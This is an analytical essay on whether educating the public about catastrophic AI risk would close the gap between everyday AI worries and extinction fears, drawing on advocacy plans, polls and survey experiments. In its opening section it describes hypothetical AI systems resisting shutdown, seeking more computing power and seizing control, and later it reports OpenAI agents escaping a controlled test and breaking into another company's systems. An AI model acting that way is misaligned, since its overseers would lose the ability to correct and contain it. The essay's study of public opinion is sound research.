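# Can public education about AI risk connect everyday worries with fears of catastrophe?

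## The gap in public attitudes and the claim that education would close it

Public concerns about artificial intelligence fall into two broad kinds. Everyday concerns are about harms people already see or expect soon, such as job loss, fraud, harm to children, higher electricity bills or a noisy data center nearby. Catastrophic concerns are that advanced AI could cause human extinction, mass death or a permanent loss of human control. In The New Republic's *To Wary Working People, AI Preemption Is the New Nafta*, a candidate for the US Congress recalls hearing both from voters in 2026. Parents asked how to protect their own aging parents from increasingly sophisticated scams. A 73-year-old watermelon grower, while discussing the cost of fertilizer and diesel, brought up "rogue bots" that "might just kill us all."

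Most people give more weight to everyday worries like scams than to fears of catastrophe, though the size of the gap depends a good deal on how pollsters ask. Some advocates think the gap exists because nobody has explained the larger danger to the public, and that people would take it seriously if somebody did.

### How advanced AI could lead to catastrophe

These advocates mostly want to teach people about superintelligence, or ASI, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly every mental task. Mint's *AI could target humans to reduce carbon dioxide* reports a simple version of the argument, which Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist, gave in September 2026. In his example, someone tells an AI system to reduce the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent system might work out that eliminating humans would do this efficiently. A more sophisticated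 one might understand that the instruction was meant to serve human welfare, but it could still create its own subgoals. An obvious one is staying switched on, since a system that is off can't finish its task. Another is taking control from people, "because that's the way to get stuff done."

The argument doesn't require anyone to give the system a malicious order. Noah Wilson, who has tried several ways of explaining it to strangers, uses the example of an AI told to design a nuclear power plant. More computing power would help with the design, so the system might try to talk a person into providing it. AI safety writers call aims that help with almost any final goal convergent instrumental goals. Extinction or permanent loss of control follows only if the system is also strong enough to overcome human resistance. Andrea Miotti argues in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must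 ban it* that swarms of autonomous systems could overpower governments and their security institutions.

The argument's premises are that companies will build such systems, that the systems will pursue goals that conflict with human survival, and that people will fail to stop them. People who know the argument well dispute each premise.

### The education claim

The education claim is that the gap between everyday and catastrophic concerns exists mainly because the public lacks information about long-term risk. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour argue flatly that awareness is the bottleneck. They write that most people find it intuitive that building something powerful and unpredictable is dangerous, and are unaware of the risk only because worried experts have not spoken plainly. Miotti runs ControlAI, a nonprofit that seeks an international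 ban on superintelligence and describes most decision-makers and most of the public as "still in the dark." In *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, Alfour (2026) complains that other policy organizations treat persuasion as the hard part, when most laypeople have not heard of the problem.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) acts on the same belief. In 2024 it shifted its priorities from technical research toward policy and communications. It believes policymakers will pass strong enough laws "if and only if" they come to understand that misaligned superhuman systems would kill everyone, and it wants to reach the general public because elected officials like to please constituents. Nate Soares argues in *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?* that society will not stop a race it does not know about.

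Wilson's version is subtler because he grants that people have heard something about AI. He concluded from many conversations with friends and family that skeptics don't understand the risks, rather than really disagreeing about them. He points to a 2023 survey by the research group Rethink Priorities, in which 67 percent of US adults thought it at least moderately likely that AI would become more intelligent than people, while 72 percent worried little or not at all. To him, this suggests that the public accepts that AI could surpass human intelligence but doesn't see the danger that implies.

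In its strongest form, the claim is that the argument for extinction risk from AI is simple enough for anyone to follow, but few people have heard it. On this view, the argument has almost no natural opponents, since extinction would kill rich and poor, left and right alike. A plain explanation should therefore bring agreement, and because extinction is worse than any electricity bill, agreement should reorder people's priorities. This claim is a special case of the information-deficit model, the theory that the public disagrees with experts because it lacks knowledge, so supplying knowledge will bring agreement.

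ControlAI's evidence comes from more than 300 meetings with lawmakers. Its staff report that most of the lawmakers had never had anyone explain extinction risk to them. About half of the British lawmakers they briefed later supported the campaign. That is a striking rate, but lawmakers who agree to a meeting are an unusual audience, and nobody measured how many similar lawmakers would have signed without a briefing. The statement they signed is also weaker than the campaign's own demands, since it mentions extinction and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems but does not mention a ban.

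A commenter on *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*, a discussion of the plan, raised "mistake vs conflict theory" as an objection. Mistake theorists attribute political disagreement to error, which information can correct, while conflict theorists attribute it to clashing interests, which information can't resolve. ControlAI's answer, in effect, is that extinction is a rare issue on which interests hardly conflict. That may be right about extinction itself, but it is less obviously right about what avoiding it would require, which Miotti and colleagues admit would include giving up economic and military advantages.

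Advocates also disagree about whether to begin with everyday concerns. Soares thinks that using job loss or data center water use to introduce the subject is dishonest and likely to backfire, and ControlAI counts it as a failure if its staff spend time promoting "job loss". Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues instead that present economic worries may lead people to consider catastrophic risk. Campaigners in the November 2026 US midterm elections seem to have started with everyday concerns. ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026), which retells a Politico investigation, credits their success to translating an abstract fear of extinction into concerns about jobs, child safety and data centers. If that account is correct, they won without teaching voters much about superintelligence.

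### Five steps

The education claim needs five things to be true, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the rest.

1. Missing knowledge. Most people must currently lack the argument. If they already have it, teaching it again will change little, however good it is. A Politico poll from September 2026, which Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* reports, suggests that the conclusion at least is no secret. People can of course have heard the conclusion and never the reasoning.

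2. Changed belief. Hearing the argument must make people more inclined to think it true. A listener can follow every premise and find one of them implausible.

3. Changed priority. People who believe the argument must also move the issue up their list. Salience is how high people rank an issue among all issues, as distinct from how worried they say they are when asked about it. The two come apart easily. After the midterms the pollster Brent Buchanan reported that AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1 percent, as Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, relates. Respondents still put AI companies among the industries they wanted Democrats to crack down on.

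4. Changed policy preference. The new priority must lead people to support policies that address the danger. Hinton and Miotti accept much the same account of the risk, yet Hinton wants independent bodies to assess advanced systems before release, as drug regulators do with medicines, and Miotti wants a worldwide ban and thinks that merely slowing down would do nothing. People can also back a restrictive policy without holding the belief. David Krueger (2026), in *The midterms weren’t really about data centers*, reads the votes against data centers as a wish to pause AI itself. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #85* is more cautious, because the local campaigns were mostly about noise, the environment and utility bills.

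5. Persistence. The change has to outlast the lesson. Miotti and colleagues assume that the average person must see a message seven to ten times just to remember it, which is why their plan includes roughly two billion advertising impressions in the United States.

ControlAI concedes some of this in its own forecast, which treats awareness as a first step and doesn't assume the remaining steps will follow automatically. The group estimates that it has about a 10 percent chance of securing a ban on a budget of $50 million a year, and says this figure comes mostly from gut feeling. One of the hurdles it lists is making superintelligence a top-ten issue in several countries.

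### Other explanations of the gap

People may know the argument but distrust whoever is making it. AI companies warn of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars to speed up development, which critics see as "either hypocrisy or fear-based marketing," according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. Dossier's *The Midterms and AI’s Credibility Problem*, a pro-AI opinion piece, also separates opposition to AI from distrust of executives who predict doom while selling the product. Politicians have encouraged this suspicion too. Los Angeles Times' *Americans want AI safety, Trump doesn’t. Guess who’s winning* (2026) reports that President Trump called the alarm a hoax, his ally David Sacks called it an "orchestrated media campaign," and Vice President Vance called AI executives' requests for regulation a "Trojan horse." If distrust is the main obstacle, a clearer explanation from the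 same people will achieve little, though hearing it from someone else might help a lot.

Another possibility is that the danger seems remote. Axios describes a typical manager who uses AI to search and to help with emails, and doesn't understand the hype. *Current Attitudes Toward AI Provide Little Data Relevant to Attitudes Toward AGI* suggests that most expert doubters don't expect human-level AI soon enough to think about it now. It also suggests that ordinary people already picture AI as the scheming machine of fiction, and that seeing a real one would make them feel more urgency without changing their beliefs. This is one writer's impression, but it explains Wilson's survey figures as well as Wilson's own theory does, because someone can expect superhuman AI and see the implication but think it is far off. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned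 with a public warning that drew 142 million views on the platform X. That episode fits either explanation, since it was both a dramatic event and a piece of information.

Other people have examined the argument for AI catastrophe and rejected it as speculative. AlgorithmWatch, a German research and advocacy group, objects in *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) that a guess about future superintelligence becomes a fixed assumption that constrains every other policy choice, and that numerical probabilities only hide ignorance. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, writing for the AI company Mechanize, complain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) that there is no standard argument to answer and no single text that unites the AI safety community. The lack of a standard argument would also be a problem for the education claim, because teachers need to know what to teach.

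The philosopher Huw Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, thinks some of this rejection comes from a failure to understand. He argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it must be before anyone may safely ignore it. As a rough standard he uses commercial aviation, which has about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, or around one accident per 10 million flights. He thinks species-threatening AI should be at least that safe, so a critic who wants to set the risk aside must be extraordinarily sure of being right. Price says anyone who calls this burden of proof unfair has not understood risk management. His argument somewhat weakens the case for casual dismissal, but it is much less effective against AlgorithmWatch, which objects that nobody can supply a meaningful probability to compare with the threshold. Price answers that decision-makers routinely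 work with rough expert judgments because they have nothing better. This is a real disagreement, and explaining the risk further will not resolve it.

Finally, people may rank present harms first for good reason. Price quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* urging readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today." A parent whose mother has just lost money to a cloned voice knows that the harm is real and who suffered it, and has something to ask a legislator for. Some critics also claim that talk of AI catastrophe draws attention away from present harms, which is known as the distraction hypothesis. Price asks why people should not care about both, and notes that decisions made now may constrain what anyone can do later. But a person who cares about both could fully understand the argument for catastrophic risk, give it some credence, and still rank present harms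 first.

### Understanding and agreeing

A campaign to educate the public could succeed by helping people understand the argument for catastrophic AI risk or by convincing them that its conclusion is true. People understand the argument if they can explain why a harmless-sounding goal might lead a system to resist being shut down, and can say which premise a skeptic would attack. An informed critic can do this and still reject the conclusion, while someone who worries because a famous scientist worries accepts the conclusion without understanding the argument. Miotti and colleagues want people to grasp intuitively how superintelligence could kill everyone, but expect them to defer to experts on the details.

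Wilson's pilot study measured whether people agreed with what they read about AI risk, but didn't test whether they could explain it. He assigned 100 Americans, 20 of them friends and family, to read one of four short texts, then asked how the reading had affected their concern about catastrophic risk and their support for federal regulation. After about three minutes with the material, 79 percent reported more concern. One text mainly reported that experts are worried, which gave readers a reason to defer but very little to understand. The text that explained literal goals and instrumental convergence produced the smallest average rise in concern, and a hypothetical story about gradual loss of control produced the largest, although the differences were small enough to be chance. Wilson takes the overall result as confirmation that education works, but people could have given the same answers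 out of fear, deference, or a wish to please him. Because he measured only agreement, he can't tell whether the texts taught readers or just persuaded them.

### What each kind of study can show

A poll taken at one moment can show how common a view is and which views go together, but not what caused them. If people who know more about AI also worry more, learning about AI may have made them worry, or worry may have led them to read about it. Poll results also depend heavily on how the question is worded. The Center for AI Safety cites another poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. That figure and Buchanan's 1 percent can both be accurate, because a voter can have many major factors but only one main one.

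In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign respondents to read different material so that they can attribute differences in the answers to what people read. To learn whether a text has any effect, they need a group that reads nothing or reads about something else. Wilson had no such group, so random assignment only let him compare the four texts with each other. Even a well-designed survey experiment usually measures people's reactions within minutes of reading, and they read the text because it was part of the task.

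A before-and-after study, which suits a lecture or a course, asks people the same questions before and after teaching to see how much each person's answers changed. Often there is no comparison group, so the researcher can't separate the effect of the teaching from that of other events. A class on AI risk held during the week of Coxon's resignation, for example, would probably have ended with more worried students whatever the teacher said. To learn whether a change lasts, the researcher has to ask again weeks or months later.

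## What opinion polls show about the size of the gap

In October 2026 ABC News, The Washington Post and the polling company Ipsos asked Americans how much risk they saw in the growth of AI. According to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), 73 percent saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65 percent that it would eliminate many jobs, 62 percent that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions without it, and 54 percent that economic inequality would grow. Extinction came last, at 33 percent. Concern about extinction was thus 21 to 40 points lower than concern about the everyday risks.

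A third of American adults see a high risk of extinction from AI, which is still a lot of people. ABC points out that about as many (34 percent) see a big chance of AI making everyday tasks easier.

Sampling error can't explain a gap this wide. Ipsos surveyed 2,545 adults between October 9 and 13, from a panel it recruits by probability sampling. The full text reprinted by The Pulse of NH gives a margin of error of 2 points, or 2.8 for questions asked of only half the sample. The answer scale matters more. *美67％民眾不認同川普放任AI發展*, a report from the Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網 that relays The Washington Post's account, describes the 33 percent who fear extinction as rating the risk "high or very high." That figure leaves out anyone who considers the risk moderate, even though a moderate risk of extinction would still be alarming.

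Forty percent of Democrats saw a high risk of extinction, against 34 percent of independents and 24 percent of Republicans. The parties were further apart on inequality, at 66 percent of Democrats and 36 percent of Republicans. The gap between concern about inequality and concern about extinction is therefore 26 points among Democrats and 12 among Republicans. It is smaller among Republicans because they worry much less about inequality, not because they fear extinction more.

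Two of the items are also hard to classify as everyday concerns. The hacking item describes AI itself as the hacker, and a few months earlier OpenAI had revealed that its agents escaped a controlled test and broke into another company's systems. Some respondents were probably thinking of criminals and others of that incident. Losing the ability to decide things without AI is similar to losing control to it, but milder and more gradual. Some of the worries this poll counts as everyday may already be about what autonomous systems will do.

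### Keeping AI under human control

Another October poll, by the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, seems to contradict this one. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that about 8 in 10 adults called it extremely or very important for the US government to ensure that AI stays under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting the country's workers. This poll therefore shows no gap between the goal closest to fears of catastrophe and the most familiar everyday one.

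The difference between the two polls' results is better explained by their questions than by a change of mood, since the AP poll came out the day before Ipsos began its interviews. Ipsos asked how high a risk is, while AP-NORC asked how important it is that government prevents something. A respondent who puts the chance of extinction at 1 in 50 could decline to call that a high risk and still think it extremely important that somebody keep AI systems in check. Huw Price recommends similar reasoning about very large harms.

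"Human control" also covers much more than extinction. People may want humans in charge for everyday reasons, such as worry about a truck that nobody can stop or a welfare office where no person can overrule the software.

It was also easy for respondents to call human control important, because they didn't have to trade it against cheaper services or a lead over China, and hardly anyone campaigns for AI outside human control. But they weren't simply agreeing with every item. Only about half gave the same importance to promoting technological innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China.

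Most Americans, Democrats and Republicans alike, already want the government to prevent loss of control, so these answers are evidence against the view that the public ignores it. People may still not know the reasoning behind the concern, and a question about importance can't show whether they do. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whom AP interviewed, gave job loss as his top concern, including the loss of his own job to self-driving trucks. He then brought up *Terminator*, "where the robots came back and killed everybody," and added that he had no way to control what happens. He has both kinds of concern, and his sense that he can do nothing about catastrophe might keep it second to job loss however well somebody explained it to him.

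### How wording changes the result

Three other American polls in 2026 asked about the end of humanity, each in a different way. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, asked how concerned people were. Public First surveyed 2,064 adults for Politico between September 13 and 15, asking how large the risk was; The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports the answers. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) covers a survey from earlier in the year, which asked 3,008 registered voters whether extinction was likely and, separately, which issues mattered most to them. The table shows these results alongside ABC's.

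| Poll | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University, September | Concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| Politico, in The Blaze, September | Size of the risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% at least moderate; 37% significant or almost certain |
| ABC News, October | Risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | 33% high |
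| Jain, May to June | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| Jain, May to June | Top two issues | 6% named AI |

The Politico poll can be reported in two quite different ways. Most news reports said that 63 percent of respondents see at least a moderate risk. That figure includes the 37 percent who call the risk significant or think destruction almost certain, a share close to ABC's 33 percent.

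Quinnipiac's higher number probably comes from the word "concerned." A person can be concerned because extinction seems fairly likely, or because it would be terrible even if it's unlikely, and the question doesn't separate the two. The word "potentially" makes the question even easier to agree with. Timing and sampling also explain some of the differences in the table, since Jain's survey preceded the summer's incidents and covered only registered voters.

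The same spread appeared three years earlier. In April 2023 YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023) asked 20,810 adults about AI causing "the end of the human race on Earth," and 46 percent were very or somewhat concerned. Later that month Rethink Priorities polled 2,444 adults, partly to check YouGov's work, but asked how likely extinction was. It estimated that 22 percent of adults thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 50 years, and 9 percent within 10. In July the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which favors a cautious approach to AI, commissioned a poll of 1,001 people. In Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023), three in four Democrats and Republicans believed that AI "could eventually" pose a threat to the existence of the human race, a claim that is hard to deny. Advocates who quote the 75 percent and skeptics who quote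 the 9 percent are both citing real answers, but to different questions.

People give AI less weight when they have to compare it with other possible causes of human extinction. When Rethink Priorities asked which threat was most likely to cause extinction, about 4 percent chose AI, fewer than chose any of the other four specific threats. YouGov also found in 2023 that at least four other possible causes of extinction concerned more Americans than AI did. A well-informed person could also put nuclear weapons first, since they exist and governments have used them, so these results don't necessarily show the ignorance that an advocate of public education would see in them.

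Polls also distinguish between harm by AI itself and harm by people using it. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52 percent were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent about autonomous AI agents doing so. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), which surveyed 2,051 adults in mid-September, likewise found that most people worry about AI acting on its own to harm people, and even more worry about people using it to harm others. Misuse ranges from cloned voices on the telephone to engineered pandemics, so it is partly an everyday worry and partly a fear of catastrophe. The argument that advocates want to teach is about AI that could do harm without a malicious person directing it, and fewer people put that risk first.

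Wording can change the measured level of everyday concern just as much as that of catastrophic concern. MarketingProfs describes a YouGov survey of 1,110 adults from late 2024 in which 36 percent were concerned about AI ending the human race, while 72 percent were not concerned about losing their own job or having their hours cut because of it. If everyday concern means worry about one's own job, then at most 28 percent had it, fewer than were concerned about extinction, which reverses the gap. The ABC figure shows that Americans do expect AI to destroy jobs, but many apparently expect other people to lose them.

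The fairest comparison uses one scale for both kinds of concern. In ABC's poll, the share of people who saw a "high risk" was 40 points larger for hacking than for extinction. YouGov asked about technology in general rather than AI, and found that 84 percent were concerned about misinformation, 83 percent about personal privacy and 41 percent about a technology ending the human race, a gap of 43 points between the first and last. Changing the wording can more than double the share of people who fear extinction, but when every item uses the same wording, extinction trails the leading everyday worry by about 40 points.

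### Concern and salience

Jain's survey is unusually helpful because it asked the same voters whether AI was likely to cause human extinction and which issues mattered most to them. Of all voters, 27 percent thought extinction likely, and 25 percent thought so but left AI out of their top two issues. That leaves about 2 percent who thought extinction likely and ranked AI in their top two, or roughly 1 in 13 of those who thought it likely. Among the other voters, about 1 in 18 ranked AI that high. Rounding makes these last two figures rough, but believing that AI would probably end humanity seems to have made very little difference to whether a voter treated it as a leading issue.

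This is a serious problem for the third of the education claim's five steps, changed priority. These voters already accept the conclusion that advocates want to teach, but it has not changed their priorities. Perhaps they chose "likely" without much conviction, or think the event is decades away. They may also think that no politician can do anything about it, or assume the question is about what government should fix this year. Jain's title says they "don't care," which goes too far, because voters could list only two issues, and one who can't afford rent and has a sick child would fill both places with those worries.

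Letting people pick two issues gives AI a better chance of being chosen than Buchanan's question about what drove people's votes, in which only 1 percent chose AI. A low result in either format shows that people put other issues first, but not that they consider AI unimportant.

Other countries show the same pattern. The Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025 and found that AI was not a prominent concern. In Great Britain, the official statistics office, ONS (2026), found in June that the issues people most often called important were the cost of living (88 percent), the National Health Service (78 percent) and the economy (70 percent). But when asked about AI, 81 percent said it could make it difficult to tell whether news or information is fake, 77 percent mentioned the use of personal data without consent, and 63 percent mentioned a greater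 chance of cybercrime.

Even when the subject is AI, more people think first of everyday life than of catastrophe. YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* reported that in November 2023, half of Britons thought first of effects on everyday life, such as jobs and society, while 18 percent thought first of risks to humanity's survival. The United Kingdom was hosting an international summit on AI safety at the time, and the newspapers were full of warnings. Both figures were still essentially the same as when YouGov had last asked, so the publicity had not visibly changed what people associate with AI.

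### Polls outside the United States

British answers vary with the question at least as much as American ones. Eighteen percent think first of survival, but in a later YouGov poll of 1,287 adults, 75 percent said they were concerned that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity, 29 percent of them very concerned. Both the wording and the result are nearly the same as in the American advocacy poll of 2023.

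Britons want the government to plan for AI threats about as much as for unlikely natural disasters. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial* found in 2023 that 64 percent wanted realistic contingency plans for threats from robots and AI. Support was similar for meteorites (62 percent) and extreme seismic events (64 percent), and much higher for nuclear threats (88 percent) and pandemics (87 percent). This kind of support is easy to give, as it is in AP-NORC's question about importance, but for AI it had risen by 20 points in a year and by 37 since 2016.

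The Politico poll of September 2026 also covered Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain, with 12,407 respondents in all six countries. 72news.ru's *Опрос Politico показал опасения американцев перед искусственным интеллектом*, a Russian report based on the news agency TASS, gives 50.8 percent for Britain, 50.2 for Canada, 48.3 for France and 45.1 for Germany as the shares who see a risk in uncontrolled AI development. That description is probably wrong, because the report's American figure, 47.7 percent, matches the 48 percent in the same poll who wanted to pause AI development, not the 63 percent who saw at least a moderate risk of destruction. If the other figures also measure support for a pause, that support is about as common in these countries as in the United States. Spain was the least worried of the six, with 39.8 percent in favor of continuing development.

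Everyday concerns differ more from country to country. YouGov asked people in several Western countries how AI would affect 17 areas of life, and scored each area by subtracting negative expectations from positive ones. On job security, Britain scored minus 56, while Italy scored plus 6 and Spain plus 10. The English-speaking countries were more negative across all 17 areas. An advocate who hopes to connect fear for jobs with fear of catastrophe would have much less worry about jobs to build on in Spain than in Britain.

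### Opinion before and after the summer of 2026

Between July and September 2026, Americans received more information about catastrophic AI risk than any campaign could have bought. OpenAI's agents broke into another company, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, and his former colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade at more than 10 percent. Then the heads of the leading AI companies called for a slowdown. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on September 20, 69 percent said they had followed news of those calls, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

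General opinion of AI barely moved. In the same poll, 39 percent said AI was having a negative effect on society. That was the highest share since the question was first asked in March, but only 3 points above August, a difference that could be due to chance in polls of this size. Quinnipiac found that 53 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March. Opinion had been steady beforehand too. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52 percent were more concerned than excited about AI in late June, compared with 50 percent a year earlier. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that the share expecting AI to harm the country over the next decade had stayed at 39 percent since the spring.

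All of these questions are about AI in general, and someone could become more afraid of extinction without changing any of those answers. The best repeated measure of catastrophic concern is YouGov's question about the end of the human race. The share of people concerned fell from 46 percent in April 2023 to 43 percent that November and 36 percent by the end of 2024. Chance is unlikely to explain a 10-point fall. Question order might explain some of it, because in April 2023 the question came last in a three-question survey on AI. Still, concern fell while prominent scientists were issuing warnings and governments were holding summits about the risks. YouGov found that concern rose again between March and June 2025.

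YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61 percent of liberals were concerned in September 2026, up from 42 percent in 2023. Among conservatives, the figure was 44 percent, almost unchanged from 45 percent in 2023. Because the comparison spans three years, it doesn't show how much of the liberal increase came in the summer of 2026.

Even a poll taken in June and repeated in October would not isolate the effect of information. The break-in was new evidence about what AI systems do, so people who became more worried afterward may have been responding to the event rather than to anyone's explanation of the risk. Politicians were also telling their supporters what to think. President Trump called the alarm a hoax, while Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a bill to ban the development of superintelligence. Liberals may have grown more worried because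 they heard the argument more often, believed the people making it, or distrusted a president who dismissed it. Conservatives may have missed the warnings, or heard and discounted them.

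## What people know about AI and how they picture its risks

Researchers have to let people explain their worries in their own words to find out whether they know the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe. Pew Research Center's *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* reports a large set of such explanations. In June 2025 Pew asked 5,023 American adults to rate AI's risks for society, and 57 percent called them high or very high. Pew asked those people for their main reason and sorted the answers into categories.

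### Worries in people's own words

The most common reason, given by 27 percent, was that AI would erode human abilities and relationships, for instance by making people lazy. Another 18 percent wrote about false information, 17 percent about people's ability to control AI, and 11 percent about crime and other misuse. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, discussed these answers on the podcast of the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours. The host said 9 percent had cited job loss.

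Control came up almost twice as often as job loss. When pollsters give people a list of worries, as ABC did in October 2026, job loss comes far ahead of extinction. The two surveys were 16 months apart, and worrying about control isn't the same as worrying about extinction. Still, some of the people who choose job loss from a list may not have brought it up themselves.

Pew's control category is also broader than what advocates mean by losing control, such as a system that resists being switched off. Pew's printed example is from a man in his sixties who expects society to regulate AI too slowly. Seventeen percent of 57 percent is about 10 percent, so roughly one adult in ten volunteered a worry about control, and some of them meant slow regulation. The other 90 percent may still have heard the argument that people could lose control of AI. Pew didn't ask how a catastrophe would happen, and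 a teacher who wrote about children losing their curiosity could know the argument well and find it less pressing.

People seem to separate misuse from loss of control, since they mention one without the other. But the misuse they describe is mostly the everyday kind. One man, for example, wrote about criminals faking people's voices and likenesses, and innocent people taking the blame.

Smaller studies had similar findings. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) summarizes interviews that Jensen and others held with 25 members of the American public and 20 AI experts. Both groups talked about secrecy, the profit motive, inequality and the need for human oversight, and the summary doesn't mention catastrophe. In an earlier British survey, described in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe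 and colleagues, 2024), about half of respondents gave a plausible definition of AI and a quarter thought mainly of robots. Respondents also felt powerless over how AI develops, much like the Minnesota truck driver who told AP about *Terminator*.

### What people take from films

Yam told 80,000 Hours that a "notable share" of the written answers mentioned *Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*, but she gave no number. She thinks that these films prepared people to fear AI decades before chatbots existed, and that nothing similar happened with smartphones or social media.

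Viewers can learn part of the argument from the films. In *2001*, the spaceship's computer kills astronauts who plan to disconnect it, which illustrates the subgoal of staying switched on that Hinton describes. But viewers may not learn that an ordinary goal could produce this behavior in a machine that feels nothing. If people think the danger depends on a conscious, hateful machine, they can dismiss it by pointing out that no such machine exists.

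The German survey by Brauner and colleagues suggests that many people don't make this mistake. It asked 1,100 members of the public to rate whether short statements about AI would come true within ten years, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from minus 100 (will not happen) to plus 100 (will happen). On average, respondents thought it more likely that humans would lose control of AI (plus 18) than that AI would have its own consciousness (minus 11) or consider humans a threat (minus 12).

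A Swedish survey suggests the opposite. Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025), in *When Will AI Transform Society?*, asked 1,026 adults in 2024 which of several developments AI would lead to. About 34 percent expected superintelligent machines beyond human control, but only 28 percent expected computers and robots that could do every job as well as people. Superintelligent machines would already be able to do every job that well, so fewer people should expect them. Some respondents may have doubted only that robots would master physical work. Others were probably picturing a rogue supercomputer like those in films, which wouldn't need to do physical work.

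### A ranking of 16 concerns

*Study Report*, by Travis M., describes a survey by the website Clearer Thinking that ranked people's concerns about AI and tested whether explaining them made a difference. In October 2025 the researchers showed 403 Americans 16 possible concerns in random order and asked how concerned they were about each, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (extremely). Misinformation ranked first, followed by scams and manipulation, authoritarian control, and job loss. Superintelligence ranked 13th, just below people secretly passing off AI's work as their own.

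The exact rank is partly due to chance, because the margins of error of many neighboring items overlap. Average concern about superintelligence was also above 2, or "somewhat concerned." The definition participants read may have lowered their concern, since it called superintelligence a "hypothetical scenario," a phrase that none of the other 15 definitions used. People were more concerned about autonomous weapons, which ranked sixth, and about gradually ceding control to AI systems, which ranked seventh. People seem to worry more about a slow loss of control than a sudden one, and Wilson's pilot weakly showed the same pattern. No separate item covered accidents, in which a system does great harm simply because it malfunctions.

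People who worried about one item tended to worry about the others. All the correlations between concerns were positive, averaging 0.48, and a single factor accounted for about half the variation in the answers. This is mild evidence against the distraction hypothesis, at least for individuals, because those who fear superintelligence also tend to fear scams. Some of the pattern may come from people who choose high numbers for every item.

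The study also included a survey experiment in which about half the participants read a one-sentence definition of each concern, and the rest read the definition plus a longer description with examples. For superintelligence, the longer text contained most of the argument for catastrophe. It gave the example of an AI told to make as much money as possible, which would therefore try to stop anyone from interfering. Across all 16 concerns, the longer descriptions raised average concern by 0.14 points, too little to distinguish from zero. Travis M. concludes that basic information is unlikely to change people's minds much.

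That conclusion is too strong for the education claim. The 0.14 is an average over 16 topics, most of them everyday ones, so we can't tell from it whether the argument about superintelligence changed anyone's views. The comparison group had also read that a superintelligent AI might harm humanity. With about 200 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a small effect. Still, the result makes it less likely that people are unworried simply because nobody has given them the details.

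### Does knowing more go with worrying more?

The Clearer Thinking study found no relationship between participants' ratings of their own knowledge of AI and their average concern about it (the correlation was minus 0.06, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero). If ignorance kept concern low, people who knew more should have worried more. Only 10 of the 403 participants called themselves experts, so the study provides little evidence about people at the top of the scale.

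In Germany, Brauner and colleagues found that people with higher "AI readiness" saw slightly less risk. AI readiness combines how well people think they understand AI with how confident they feel using it. Its correlation with perceived risk was minus 0.175, which accounts for about 3 percent of the differences in how much risk people saw. Age correlated slightly more strongly, with older people seeing more risk.

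In the Swedish survey, people who felt they knew more about AI were more likely to expect it to matter, but hardly more likely to expect it to be safe. Fors Connolly and colleagues sorted respondents into three groups by their pattern of answers. The optimists, 46.7 percent of the sample, expected medical breakthroughs and few harms. The ambivalent group, 42.2 percent, mostly expected medical breakthroughs too, but also mass unemployment, damage to democracy and, in 65 percent of cases, uncontrollable superintelligence. The remaining 11.2 percent were skeptics, who expected AI to change little in either direction. According to the paper's summary, optimists rated their own knowledge of AI higher, but the difference was with the skeptics. The odds of being an optimist rather than a skeptic were 2.8 times as high for people who rated their knowledge highly, while the difference between optimists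 and the ambivalent group was small enough to be due to chance. Among those who expected uncontrollable superintelligence, people who felt more knowledgeable expected it slightly later.

All three results rely on people's descriptions of themselves, which are a poor guide to what they know. In the Clearer Thinking study, 74 percent claimed at least moderate knowledge of AI. But Brauner and colleagues report that when Pew asked Americans in 2023 to spot AI in everyday situations, only a small percentage could do so accurately. They also cite Lee and others (2024), who found that people with more education, more interest in politics and more knowledge of ChatGPT saw AI as riskier. Lee's group suggests that such people are more critical in general. Their finding contradicts the German one, most likely because "knowledge" means different things in each study. It can refer to feeling comfortable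 with a technology or to following the news about it.

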